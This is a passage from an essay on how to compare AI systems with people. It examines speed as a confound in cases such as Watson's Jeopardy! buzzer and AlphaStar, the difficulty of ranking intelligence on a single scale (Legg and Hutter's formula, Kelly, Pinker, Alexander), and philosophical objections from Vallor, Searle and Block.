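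Erdil prefers to compare total arithmetic. He takes an estimate that the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, about what one high-end AI chip of the time could do, and concludes that AI models did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense. Total arithmetic is a better measure than clock rate, but it also leaves out what a system can use its operations for, which is what we want to know when we ask who thinks better. A language model needs between 10¹¹ and 10¹² operations per token, so by Erdil's arithmetic a brain has the capacity to run one at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second, but nobody can do this in their head.

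### What speed can buy

Bostrom distinguishes a *speed superintelligence*, which could do what a human does but much faster, from a *quality superintelligence*, which could carry out intellectual tasks that people can't manage in practice. He also describes a collective kind, made of many smaller minds working together. *Superintelligence 5* compares the three to bakers, who can outdo one another by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. Bostrom thinks each kind of superintelligence could eventually lead to the others. For example, a fast mind would have time to invent better ways of thinking, and a better mind could design faster hardware.

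Speed and quality of thinking are hard to separate entirely. With enough paper and time, a person could carry out by hand the steps of any computer program, even one far more intelligent than they are. A human can therefore compute anything that a quality superintelligence can, and the two seem to differ only in speed, though the person would die long before producing a first sentence and need not understand any of the steps. *Quality superintelligence*, an entry by Pablo and Leo in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, follows Bostrom in requiring such a system to be at least as fast as a typical human mind. Without this condition, a program that plays chess by examining every possible game would count as far better than any grandmaster, even though the sun would burn out before it made its first move.

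This gives a reply to the objection. A system with time to spare can try something, check whether it worked and try again. Suppose a program has a 1 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. Its chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

which is 63 percent for 100 attempts and over 99 percent for 500. If a human expert has time for only one attempt and succeeds 40 percent of the time, the program comes out ahead despite being forty times worse per attempt.

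The reply depends on being able to check the answers. If nobody can tell which of the program's 100 answers is good, picking one at random brings its chance of success back to 1 percent. Extra attempts also don't help if they all repeat the same mistake. Speed therefore helps most in work such as programming, where someone can run the code and see whether it passes, and least in work where even experts can't recognize a good answer.

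Chess lets us calculate what a given amount of speed is worth. Take 35 as a typical number of legal moves in a position. A program that checks every line of play has 35 positions to examine after one half-move (one player's turn), 1,225 after two, and 35 times as many again for each half-move after that. If its computer becomes *S* times faster, it can look ahead in the same time by a further

log *S* / log 35

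half-moves. A thousandfold speed-up therefore buys about 1.9 half-moves, or roughly one extra turn for each player.

A better method gains more from the same speed-up. If you are thinking of moving your queen and see that your opponent could take it, you needn't examine the other 34 replies, because that one is enough to reject the move. Programmers call this pruning. In the ideal case, where the program always looks at the best moves first, pruning roughly doubles how far ahead it can search.

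| Speed-up | Extra half-moves, checking everything | Extra half-moves, ideal pruning |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 times | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| 1,000,000 times | 3.9 | 7.8 |
| 10,000,000 times | 4.5 | 9.1 |

The last row uses the supposed speed gap between neurons and processors. All of that extra speed would let a program that checks every possible move search a little over two moves further for each side. A better search method can help nearly as much as the faster hardware. To look eight half-moves ahead, an exhaustive search has to examine about 2.25 trillion positions and an ideally pruned one about 3 million, which is equivalent to making the computer 750,000 times faster.

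Searching a few half-moves deeper can still decide a match. Erdil notes that around 1997, chess programs on ordinary computers were rated 2400 to 2500, while Deep Blue, running on a supercomputer, played at about Kasparov's level. Hardware was a large difference between them, though not the only one, which suggests that speed made possible a result that nobody could then get from a home computer.

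Research may give similarly poor returns on extra thinking. One member of the reading group on Bostrom's book counted entries in four lists of significant advances and found that advances per scientist had fallen by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000 from 1800 to 2000. He thought the number of scientists had grown by about as much, which would leave the total number of advances unchanged. Other members replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. A researcher who worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, said that each experiment he published was much harder than the one before. The count is weak evidence, because people who compile lists of great discoveries may pick about the same number from every period. It also concerns the effect of adding scientists, and a single faster mind would avoid some of the trouble scientists have keeping up with each other's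 work. But it is a reason to doubt that thinking a thousand times as much produces a thousand times the results.

### Watson's buzzer

In February 2011, IBM's question-answering computer Watson played the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* against Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, arguably its two best human players. Watson won with 77,147 points to Jennings's 24,000 and Rutter's 21,600 (Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues, 2014, *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!*). It won partly because of how it used the buzzer, though many viewers took the result as a victory in knowledge.

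In *Jeopardy!*, players may press their buzzers only after the host finishes reading the clue, and the first to press answers. Anyone who presses early has to wait a fraction of a second before trying again. IT Jungle reports that Watson received each clue as text at the moment it appeared to the humans, so all three players could think while the host read. If more than one of them knew the answer by the end of the reading, it went to the player with the fastest reaction.

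Watson's human opponents watched for a light that came on when the buzzers opened, while Watson received an electronic signal. A surgeon told The New Yorker (2011) that a person takes about 300 milliseconds to recognize such a signal and another 100 to press the button. Watson could do it in about eight milliseconds. Good players try to anticipate the light but can rarely time it that precisely.

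The show's staff foresaw the problem and insisted that Watson press a real button with a mechanical finger. IBM's estimates suggest that Watson was still faster on the buzzer, although Popular Science's *In Warmup Match, Jeopardy All-Stars Defeated By IBM's Supercomputer Watson* said that this "pretty much eliminates" the computer's split-second advantage. Tesauro and colleagues estimated that when Watson and both opponents all tried to answer, Watson would win the buzzer 80 percent of the time against average contestants, 73 percent against champions and 70 percent against the very best players. Three equally quick players would each win a third of the time. On a hundred clues that everybody knows, then, Watson would answer 70 and the two best humans about 15 each, even though all three know the same answers.

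Jennings made the same point afterwards. In a passage reprinted in Newsday's *Ken Jennings on Watson, IBM*, he wrote that games between people are more often won "by the fastest thumb than the fastest brain", and that Watson couldn't be beaten on speed. Another former champion complained in Discover's *Jeopardy Champion* that the match was unfair, partly because Watson's makers could study every practice game it lost, while Jennings and Rutter had hardly any experience of losing.

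Watson still needed to know things. A wrong answer costs a player the value of the clue, so someone who is right with probability *p* on a clue worth *V* dollars gains on average

*pV* − (1 − *p*)*V* = (2*p* − 1)*V*

A player who is right half the time gains nothing on average by being first to the buzzer, while one who is right nine times in ten gains 80 percent of the clue's value. Watson's practice record also shows that its success depended on more than the buzzer. It finished first in 47 of 73 games against ordinary contestants and, after IBM improved it, in 39 of 55 against champions. Its estimated advantage on the buzzer was smaller against the champions, yet it won a larger share of its games, so the improvement must have come from its answers and its strategy. In IBM's simulations, better choices about betting, clue selection and buzzing raised Watson's chance of winning from 50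 to 70 percent.

Information Today defended the buzzer result by arguing that speed is paramount in information retrieval. But someone searching for information cares about the time between asking a question and getting the answer, whereas the buzzer measured the time between a signal and a button press. People usually worked out their answers sooner than Watson did, especially when the clue was short. Because everyone had to wait for the host, they lost that lead, and the advantage went to whoever pressed the button fastest.

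Quizbowl, a competition for American school and university teams, also uses a buzzer, but in a way that measures knowledge much better. In *Quizbowl*, Rodriguez, Feng and colleagues (2019) explain that players may interrupt at any word, and that the clues in each question run from obscure to easy. One question begins with an opera's librettist, who appeared at its premiere as a character asking for a glass of wine. It ends by asking for the Mozart opera named after an enchanted woodwind instrument. Almost anyone who has heard of *The Magic Flute* can answer after the last clue, but a player who buzzes after the first sentence must know the opera well. Rodriguez and colleagues say that computers can answer most of these questions at some point, and that the challenge is to do it earlier. The first player to press still wins, but pressing first mostly shows that the player needed less information.

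### AlphaStar's hands

A similar dispute followed DeepMind's work on StarCraft II, a war game in which players build armies and command dozens of units at once in real time. In January 2019, DeepMind announced that its program AlphaStar had beaten two professionals, TLO and MaNa, each by five games to none. The company pointed out that AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions a minute, fewer than either opponent, and took about a third of a second to react.

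Players objected that an average could hide bursts of speed in battles. A program could average 280 actions a minute by making 200 in a ten-second fight and only 80 in the other fifty seconds, and no human hand can issue 200 useful, accurate commands in ten seconds. Human players also pad their averages with repeated clicks that do nothing. AlphaStar had another physical advantage, because it could take in every visible part of the map at once while its opponents had to move a camera. When MaNa later played a version that had to use the camera, he won.

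DeepMind tightened the limits for the version it described in *Nature* that October. This AlphaStar had to use the camera and could make at most 22 distinct actions in any five seconds. It reached Grandmaster, the game's top league, and ranked above 99.8 percent of ranked human players. This result is less spectacular than winning ten out of ten games against professionals, but it is better evidence about strategy, because the program could no longer win fights by issuing commands faster than any human could. AlphaStar still had physical advantages, since it never tired or clicked in the wrong place, and someone had to decide to allow them.

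### Results that depend on the time limit

Giving both sides more time can also change who wins. In the discussion of Erdil's post, one reader claimed that whenever AI can do a task, it does it far faster than people. Erdil answered that chess programs on the home computers of 1997 could match the best humans only with vastly more computing time. He suspected the claim was true by definition, because people don't say AI can do a task until it beats the best humans under normal conditions. The reader replied that extra time for both sides favored the humans. In correspondence chess, where players may spend days on a move, people could follow the few most promising lines very deeply, while programs spent their effort on a great many bad ones. The same programs did best in fast games, which gave people too little time to plan.

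METR, which tests the abilities of AI systems, found a similar reversal in 2024 with RE-Bench, a set of seven AI research engineering tasks, such as making code run faster without changing what it computes. With two hours for each task, the best AI agents (models equipped with tools to act on a computer) scored about four times as high as human experts. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 they scored about twice as high as the best agent. The 32 hours were a total over several attempts, of which only the best counted.

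This is what one would expect if the agents' results came mostly from speed. They could write and test a solution far faster than a person, which is a large advantage when the person has barely had time to understand the problem. The experts started slowly but made better use of additional hours. Someone who saw only the two-hour scores would have concluded that AI outperformed the experts, although the 32-hour scores showed the opposite.

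The experts overtook the agents at around eight hours, but those agents were from 2024. METR's time horizons, which measure how long a task AI systems can complete, have since grown many times over, so that figure is no longer a safe estimate of when people pull ahead.

### When speed belongs in the comparison

Whether speed should count depends on the claim. Speed is a confound, an outside factor that distorts a comparison, when it comes from an ability other than the one the claim is about. Watson's speed on the buzzer was a confound for the claim that it knew more than Jennings, and AlphaStar's bursts of rapid actions were one for the claim that it was the better strategist. Experimenters can often find out how much a confound matters by removing it, as DeepMind partly did by capping AlphaStar's actions. If the machine still wins, the test supports the claim.

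In some jobs, speed is part of doing the work well. A conference interpreter who delivers a perfect translation ten minutes late has failed, and so has a doctor who reaches the right diagnosis after the patient has died. If a machine were faster at these jobs and no less accurate, it would be reasonable to call it better. Mathematical proofs, however, are not judged by how quickly they were found. Andrew Wiles worked for about seven years on his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A machine that found the same proof in an afternoon would have saved a great deal of time, but the proof would be no better.

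Many jobs fall between these cases. A company might prefer a decent report today to an excellent one next month, while a court might wait for the excellent one. The international chess federation keeps separate ratings for standard, rapid and blitz games, and a player can rank higher on one list than on another. Anyone claiming that AI outperforms people at research or programming could likewise state how long each side had. Measurement can then show who does better in two hours and who does better in a month, but someone who wants a single winner still has to decide which matters more.

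## Can people and machines be ranked on a single scale of intelligence?

One thinker can be better than another in ways other than speed. In the early 1960s, Paul Armer of RAND, an American research institute, compared thinking with transport in *Attitudes Toward Intelligent Machines*, reprinted in the 1963 anthology *Computers and Thought*. A jet is faster than a ship, but a ship carries far more cargo. A jeep can cross ground that would wreck a jet, and a person on foot can reach places where no jeep can go. Each of the four is best in some respect, and nobody thinks we are missing a fact because we can't say which is best at transport overall.

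Armer also drew a chart of thinking with two dimensions, speed and sophistication. A computer doing sums is far along the speed axis but low on sophistication, while a mathematician working on a proof is slow and sophisticated. A machine that is both faster and more sophisticated than a person is clearly ahead on this chart, but there is no overall ranking if the machine is faster and less sophisticated.

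One thing *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every dimension compared and better on at least one. A new jet that is faster, roomier and cheaper to run than an old one dominates it on those three dimensions. Neither a jet nor a ship dominates the other, because the jet is faster and the ship carries more, so to rank them we have to decide how much extra cargo makes up for an hour's delay.

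### Turning two scores into one

Suppose an AI system and a person take two tests, each marked out of 100. The AI scores 90 on the first and 40 on the second, and the person scores 60 on both. There are several ordinary ways to combine the scores.

| Way of combining the scores | AI (90, 40) | Person (60, 60) | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 65 | 60 | AI |
| Geometric mean (square root of the product) | 60 | 60 | Neither |
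| Lower of the two scores | 40 | 60 | Person |

The average suits work in which strength at one task makes up for weakness at another. The lower score suits work that fails if any part of it fails, such as flying a plane, where a pilot who takes off well but lands badly is unsafe. The geometric mean is a compromise that favors balance, since doubling one score exactly offsets halving the other.

Even people who agree to use an average can disagree about how much each test should count. If the first test makes up a share *w* of the total, the AI's result is

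90*w* + 40(1 − *w*) = 40 + 50*w*

and the person's is 60 whatever *w* is. The AI therefore leads only if *w* is more than 0.4, that is, if the first test counts for more than 40 percent.

Adding up the marks doesn't avoid the choice. If the examiners had marked the second test out of 200, the same answers would have earned the AI 90 and 80 and the person 60 and 120. The person would then have led by 180 to 170.

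The scores are a matter of fact, and more testing can correct them, but it can't show how much each task should count. People have to choose the weights, and their reasons can be better or worse depending on what they want the ranking for.

When one side dominates, the choice of rule for combining the scores no longer affects which side leads. If the AI had scored 70 and 65, it would lead by 10 marks on one test and 5 on the other, so it would lead by between 5 and 10 marks on any weighted average. It would also lead on the geometric mean and on the lower of the two scores. More generally, a rule can put the dominating side behind only if it sometimes lowers the overall score when a test score rises.

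### Objections to the ladder

The technology writer Kevin Kelly argues in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay on his blog The Technium, that "smarter than humans" is "a meaningless concept" because intelligence has many dimensions. He rejects the common picture of intelligence as a ladder, with mice near the bottom, chimpanzees higher up, Einstein near the top and room above him for machines. He doubts that anyone could rank an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a blue whale by intelligence. A squirrel remembers for years where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is dim in other ways. Calculators likewise beat us at arithmetic but at nothing else.

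These examples make a good case against ranking every animal and machine on a single scale. They don't show that "smarter than humans" is meaningless, because some pairs can be ranked even if others can't. We can rank the new jet against the old one even though we can't rank either against a ship. A machine that surpassed people on every dimension Kelly could name would be smarter than humans in a clear sense.

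Kelly also appeals to evolution. He points out that every living species has three billion years of successful reproduction behind it, so bacteria are as highly evolved as we are. This is a sound objection to ranking species by how evolved they are, but it doesn't show that they can't be ranked by intelligence, because bacteria could have survived just as long without being able to work anything out.

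The psychologist Steven Pinker also rejects the single scale for machines, even though he defends intelligence tests for people. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarize this pattern in a single number, *g*, for general intelligence. The writer Sarah Constantin asked, if *g* measures something real in people, why we could not extend the scale beyond the cleverest person ever. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson published Pinker's answer in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* (2022).

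Pinker argues that *g* exists only because people who score well on one test tend to score well on others. He compares it to a magazine's overall rating of cars. A car with a more powerful engine often has a better sound system too, so one rating can summarize both, but the rating doesn't explain how engines work, and nobody could build a "supervehicle" by extending it. He adds that if superintelligence just meant a very high IQ score, we would have had it since the 1970s, when a few lines of code could already recall strings of digits far better than any person. He thinks it makes no sense to ask what GPT-3's IQ is.

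We can give a language model an IQ test, but we can't assume that its score means what it would mean for a person. Someone who does very well on the test can probably also follow a complicated recipe or plan a journey, because these abilities tend to go together in people, but the program that recalled digit strings could do neither.

### Familiar and strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) take the objection further. They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider's critique of what they call the linear model, in which AI climbs from narrow skills to human-level general intelligence and then to superintelligence. Schneider describes today's chatbots as *savant systems*, which far exceed people at some tasks and fall well below them at others. Such a system might never go through a humanlike stage. To match an ordinary person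 on every task, it would have to get worse at what it does best and better at the rest. Schneider warns that people who wait for humanlike AI as a sign of approaching superintelligence could therefore fail to notice that it is near.

A defender of the linear model could reply that AI must still pass through the human level overall, even if its mix of abilities is different. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare this to climbing a mountain, where everyone who reaches the top passes the three-quarter mark, though not by the same path. They accept the reasoning but deny that general intelligence has a definite summit or three-quarter mark. To get a single score for it, somebody would have to divide thinking into types of task, weight each type and combine the results. One way of doing this might give a system a score of 3.56, but there would always be another, about equally plausible, that gave a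 very different score.

They replace the single scale with a distinction between *familiar intelligence*, which resembles ours, and *strange intelligence*, which doesn't. The difference is a matter of degree and depends on how closely an intelligence resembles ours, not on how good it is. A dog's intelligence is more familiar to us than an octopus's, and an AI's is stranger than either. An intelligence can also be familiar in its behavior but strange in how it produces that behavior.

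An image-recognition program may identify thousands of objects correctly and then confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle. On a single scale of intelligence, a mistake that no toddler would make seems to put the program below toddlers. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that people fall for optical illusions, which might look just as ridiculous to a creature that didn't, and nobody concludes from this that people lack general intelligence. They apply the same reasoning to successes, so an above-average score on an IQ test doesn't establish broad ability either.

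Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument against precise scores is convincing, but it doesn't make every ranking arbitrary. A second plausible model can reverse the result for the AI that scored 90 and 40, but no sensible model can reverse a ranking in which one system dominates the other. They themselves say that chess programs are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness", a ranking that holds when the weights change.

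They also expect people to keep some advantages for as long as our architecture differs from AI's. This prediction doesn't follow from intelligence having many dimensions. Systems that work differently are likely to fail differently, but one can still outperform the other in nearly all conditions, as a quartz clock keeps better time than a pendulum clock almost anywhere.

### Could one system win at everything?

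Kelly similarly predicts that AIs will exceed us in many dimensions, but that "no one entity will do all we do better". This prediction doesn't require a common scale. It is empirical, because a single machine that did everything better than people would refute it, unlike his claim that "smarter than humans" has no meaning.

His evidence comes from engineering. Different machines have beaten people at running, lifting and cutting, yet after 200 years of industry no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. He thinks minds face the same trade-offs, so a general-purpose mind can't do each job as well as a specialist. But people are general-purpose too. A general AI could lose to a chess program at chess and to a calculator at arithmetic and still beat a person at both.

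The neuroscientist Erik Hoel supports Kelly in a 2017 essay on his site, The Intrinsic Perspective. He asks us to imagine an organism that is fitter in every environment than the fittest creature now living there. It would have to be hardier than a tardigrade, multiply faster than bacteria and hunt better than a pack of orcas. He says we can define such a creature but nobody could build it, and he thinks the same is true of a superintelligence.

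Hoel also cites Wolpert and Macready's "no free lunch" theorems, under which an algorithm that does better on one class of problems does worse on another. For example, averaged over all possible sequences of heads and tails, every prediction rule, including "same as last time", is right exactly half the time. But people don't face all possible sequences. Where wet days tend to follow wet days, "same as yesterday" is right more often than its opposite, and it doesn't matter to a forecaster that the rule would fail in a world where the weather alternates. Hoel grants that the theorems ignore how likely each problem is, and bases his argument on the looser principle that getting better at some things makes a system worse at others.

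A reader of the essay replied that no such principle stops humans from being better than lizards at a huge variety of problems. There may be a limit beyond which every gain brings a loss elsewhere, but humans could be far from it. The reader added that an AI could rearrange its software for each new task, which an organism can't do with its body. Hoel later updated his essay to say that single AI agents now do very well across several tasks, and that he expects human-equivalent general AI in his lifetime. He still thinks true superintelligence is impossible.

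Pinker and Aaronson disagreed about a prediction, though at first they seemed to be arguing about a word. Pinker had called superintelligence incoherent and compared it to Superman's powers. Anyone can define flight, X-ray vision and enormous strength as one "superpower", and would recognize someone who had it, but nothing in the world has all three. Aaronson answered that something we could recognize is coherent even if it is impossible to build. A perpetual motion machine is coherent in this way, so Pinker's objection was about what can exist.

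On that question, Pinker argued mostly from difficulty and cost. He pointed out that even a single task such as driving had proved very hard to automate, and that it isn't clear who would pay to reproduce a whole human being. Aaronson replies by imagining a nineteenth-century skeptic who hears about a device for talking to friends, playing music, keeping a calendar and doing difficult calculations. The skeptic could reasonably have asked why anyone would combine such different abilities, and would have been right that each would be hard to build. But one computer can run many programs, so combining them turned out to be practical. Pinker's points are reasons to expect dominance to come late or never, and evidence about engineering and economics can strengthen or weaken them.

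Dominance is a demanding standard even for a very good system. If an AI has a 99 percent chance of beating a person on each task, independently of the others, its chance of winning on all 100 out of 100 tasks is 37 percent. For 1,000 tasks, it is about 1 in 23,000. People don't dominate squirrels either, because squirrels have a better memory for acorns.

Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that no way of acting dominates any other across all the environments a computer could simulate. This is because if two agents ever act differently, some environment rewards what the first one does and punishes what the second one does, and another environment does the reverse. Anyone who claims that one agent dominates another therefore has to limit the claim to certain tasks. Aaronson limits his to "everything important that we can do", which requires someone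 to decide what is important.

### A formula for general intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter proposed a single score that covers every task. They started from the definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and expressed it mathematically.

They describe every task as an exchange between an agent and an environment. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will come up heads, and keeps both coins after a correct guess. Always guessing one head is best if the coins are fair, while a more intelligent player would notice if they were biased and change the guess. The intelligence of an agent π is then

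Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, and it is never more than 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so 2^(−K(μ)) is a weight that halves with each extra bit. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about one in a million. Doing well in the first counts for 1,024 times as much as doing equally well in the second.

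Legg and Hutter could not weight all environments equally, because there are infinitely many of them. They give more weight to simple ones because they regard preferring simple explanations as part of intelligence. For example, most people say that 10 comes after 2, 4, 6, 8, but the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also produces those four numbers, followed by 58. 10 is the correct answer on intelligence tests. An agent that expects simple patterns will do best, on average, in environments where simple patterns are common.

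Some of the resulting rankings match common sense. The chess computer Deep Blue would score very low, because chess is only one environment, and not a very simple one. A basic program that keeps a table of which actions have paid off would score higher, since it could learn a little in almost any environment. Legg and Hutter don't know where a person would rank. People should do well in extremely simple environments, but our brains are specialized for information from human senses, and some learning algorithms might outperform us in other environments. Nobody can calculate the exact score of any agent, because no program can work out K for every environment.

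Hoel claims that even Einstein would score low, because people are bad at most possible problems, such as spotting two pixels of the same color on a television screen. The number of problems people are bad at isn't enough to show this, because the formula gives some problems more weight than others. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) criticizes the measure for the opposite reason, that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments that can be described in 100 bits or fewer, although almost all environments need more.

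The larger difficulty is that the weights depend on program length, which depends on the language the program is written in, or, in Legg and Hutter's terms, on the reference machine. Changing the machine changes any length by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates from one machine to the other. Legg and Hutter expect this number to be small for reasonable machines. But each extra bit halves a weight, so even a 20-bit translator could change a weight by a factor of about a million.

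Eight years later, Hutter and Jan Leike showed how much the choice of reference machine matters. They constructed machines that give a large weight to unusual environments, such as one that behaves normally while an agent obeys a fixed rule but never rewards it again once it breaks the rule. By choosing such machines, they could bring the score of any agent that a computer can run as close as they liked to the maximum. They could do the same in the other direction for AIXI, the theoretical agent that scores highest on Legg and Hutter's measure, bringing its score close to the minimum. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

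A defender who rejects these machines as contrived and insists on a natural one would have to say what makes a machine natural, and Leike and Hutter report that no answer is in sight. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) treats Legg and Hutter's formula as one member of a family of measures, each with its own set of weights. The formula gives a single scale only after someone has chosen the weights. The same is true of averaging two test scores, which involves two tasks instead of infinitely many.

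### Intelligence as an ordinary word

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander thinks we can use the word "intelligence" without any such formula. In *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he compares it with strength. When he says that the boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than his grandmother, he means that Tyson would beat her at lifting weights, wrestling, gripping and many other things. Whether Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger may have no objective answer, because one might win at boxing and the other at lifting, but we still use the word "strong". Similarly, Einstein is more intelligent than a toddler, but there may be no answer to whether he was more intelligent than Beethoven.

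Alexander argues that such words are useful because the abilities they cover tend to go together. Among people, verbal and math scores on the SAT, an American college admission test, have a correlation of 0.72 (1 would mean that each score perfectly predicted the other). The grip strengths of a person's two hands have a correlation of 0.76. If arm strength had nothing to do with grip or with winning fights, he says, we could drop the word "strength". When abilities go together, people who weight them differently will still rank most pairs in the same order.

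This is a good answer to Kelly's claim that "smarter" is meaningless. But it lets us rank people against machines only if the abilities are correlated across both groups. Alexander's evidence is that humans beat chimpanzees, cows and fish at both halves of the SAT, and that the language model GPT-4 beat its predecessors GPT-3 and GPT-2 at both. That supports ranking one language model above another, or a person above a cow. It doesn't show that a model that beats a person at one task will beat the same person at another. Programs in the 1970s could recall digits better than people, but that advantage did not extend to other tasks.

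Alexander had considered the mixed case six years earlier, in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* on Slate Star Codex. He suggested that self-driving cars were already much better than people at judging distances and reacting quickly, but much worse at coping with ice or with animals running into the road. Perhaps machines seem to spend years at about the human level because they are superhuman at some parts of a task and subhuman at others, which average out in between. Two cars with the same average could then have different kinds of accidents, and a driver in a snowy region would have good reason to prefer the one that copes better with ice.

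Alexander does not expect AI to be smarter than people in every way, since people aren't smarter than chimpanzees in every way. He expects it to be smarter in enough ways that comparing us with chimpanzees will feel appropriate. A ranking can be secure even if the leader isn't better at every task. Suppose an AI leads a person by 20 marks on each of 98 tasks and trails by 20 on each of two others. The person has the higher weighted average only if those two tasks carry more than half of the total weight. Defending that weighting would require a very good reason, such as that one of the two tasks is keeping a patient alive.

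The claim that AI dominates people on these tasks therefore requires only a list of tasks and a set of scores, while the claim that AI is smarter than people overall also requires a weighting, even when the lead is as lopsided as 98 to 2 and nearly any weighting would give the same answer. Some definitions of AGI set the weighting in advance by adding up scores for a list of abilities. Without an agreed weighting, two people can look at scores of 90 and 40 for an AI and 60 and 60 for a person and disagree about which is smarter, without either being wrong about the evidence.

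## Could a machine win every test and still not count as outperforming people?

If a machine led people on every test, nobody would need to argue about how much each test should count. Some philosophers would still deny that it had outperformed us, and more tests would not persuade them. They hold that words such as "think", "understand" and "superhuman" refer to something that test scores don't measure. Their opponents suspect them of choosing definitions that no machine could satisfy.

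### Vallor and Bengio

In September 2023, two speakers at a machine learning conference disagreed about the word "superhuman". Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, was warning audiences that people could lose control of superhuman AI within a few years. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, had just given a keynote criticizing that kind of language. She described their exchange in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, published in Noema magazine in 2024.

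Three months earlier, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* on his website, Bengio had defined a superhuman AI as one that "outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks". Vallor asked him how a system with no conscious self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman just by solving problems faster. Bengio interrupted to ask whether she didn't think her brain was a machine, and then asked why a silicon machine couldn't perform any of the computations that a brain does. Later in the session he returned to her question and seemed to want common ground, and Vallor is still not sure what he believes. But she concluded that they disagreed about what human beings can do and how we should describe it, not about machines.

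Bengio asked whether a machine could ever do what a brain does. Vallor asked whether a machine that doesn't yet do it deserves to be called superhuman, so his questions don't answer hers. She considers computational theories of the mind mistaken or incomplete, but allows that the brain might be a kind of biological computer. Even if it is, today's AI could still be unable to do most of what the brain does.

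Bengio's written work defends the definition better. The FAQ is about catastrophe, and the abilities that worry him include strategic reasoning, manipulation and hacking. He adds that an AI needn't beat us at everything to be a threat, since even a virus, which he calls the least intelligent entity, could destroy humanity. Someone judging whether a program could shut down a power station needs to know what it can do, and gains little from knowing whether it feels anything. *Catastrophic AI risks and the governance of AGI projects* (Bengio, 2024) also defines AGI by performance on most tasks. Vallor agrees with him that putting unreliable AI in charge of critical infrastructure is dangerous and that it needs to be regulated, but she thinks he can make that case without the word "superhuman".

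To Vallor, "superhuman" means "human, but more so". Superman can fly, but he also loves, grieves and doubts as we do, and a rocket that only flies isn't superhuman. Cheetahs outrun us, but nobody calls them superhuman. If beating people at one task were enough, she says, we would have had superhuman machines since the Second World War, when the British computer Colossus broke codes faster than people could. Bengio's requirement of a "vast array" of tasks excludes Colossus, but Vallor objects that adding more tasks still treats a human being as a versatile machine for completing them.

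Vallor is right about how we use "superhuman" for a whole being. But we also use it for a single ability, as in a calculator's superhuman arithmetic. In that sense, a cheetah has superhuman speed. "Superhuman AI" could mean either, and Bengio has told his readers which he intends. "Outperform" is less of a problem because it doesn't suggest that the winner resembles the loser. Vallor herself says that airplanes and cheetahs travel faster than any human runner.

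Her question about whether everything a human does is a task is harder to answer. Her example is playing with your child. We could count how often the child laughs, and a robot might get more laughs than a parent, but few parents would stop playing because of that. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", which leaves out playing with your child. A machine could meet that definition without having been compared with us at anything other than paid work.

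### Four arguments about thinking

Philosophers had been asking what a perfect score would leave out for decades before this exchange. The best-known argument is John Searle's *Chinese room*, from his 1980 paper *Minds, Brains, and Programs*:

1. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. It tells him which Chinese characters to hand out in response to the characters that people pass in.
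2. The rulebook is so good that people outside can't tell his answers from a native speaker's.
3. The man doesn't understand a word of the conversation, because he only matches characters by their shapes.
4. A computer running a program also only manipulates symbols according to rules about their form.
5. Therefore running a program, however good it is, isn't enough for understanding.

A common reply is that the man is only one part of the system, and the whole room understands Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answered that if the man memorized the rulebook and worked outdoors, he would be the whole system and still wouldn't know what any of the characters meant. Some defenders of the reply say the man's head would then contain two minds, only one of which knows Chinese. Testing the man's answers can't settle the dispute, because both sides agree about every answer he would give.

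Searle believed that machines can think, because he regarded the brain as a machine that does, so Bengio's question about the brain doesn't answer him. He denied that a machine can think just by running the right program. His argument assumes that the room answers as well as a native speaker, and it would be unaffected if the room's answers were better than anyone's. Someone who accepts the argument can therefore consistently say that a program outperforms every human translator but understands nothing.

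Ned Block described a different machine in 1981. Its programmers list every sensible conversation of up to, say, an hour. Whenever the judge types something, the machine finds a listed conversation that matches the exchange so far and types the next line. Such a machine could pass Turing's test just by looking up replies in a table. In a Daily Nous discussion, the philosopher Tim Maudlin uses this example against the *Nature* comment by Chen and colleagues. He says that nobody would call the table itself intelligent, only the people who wrote it.

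Nobody could build the table. If the judge sends ten messages, each chosen from only 1,000 possibilities, the table needs a reply for each of about 10³⁰ sequences of messages. With 27 messages it needs 10⁸¹ replies, more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe. Maudlin responds that this doesn't matter, because the example only has to show that good answers don't guarantee intelligence.

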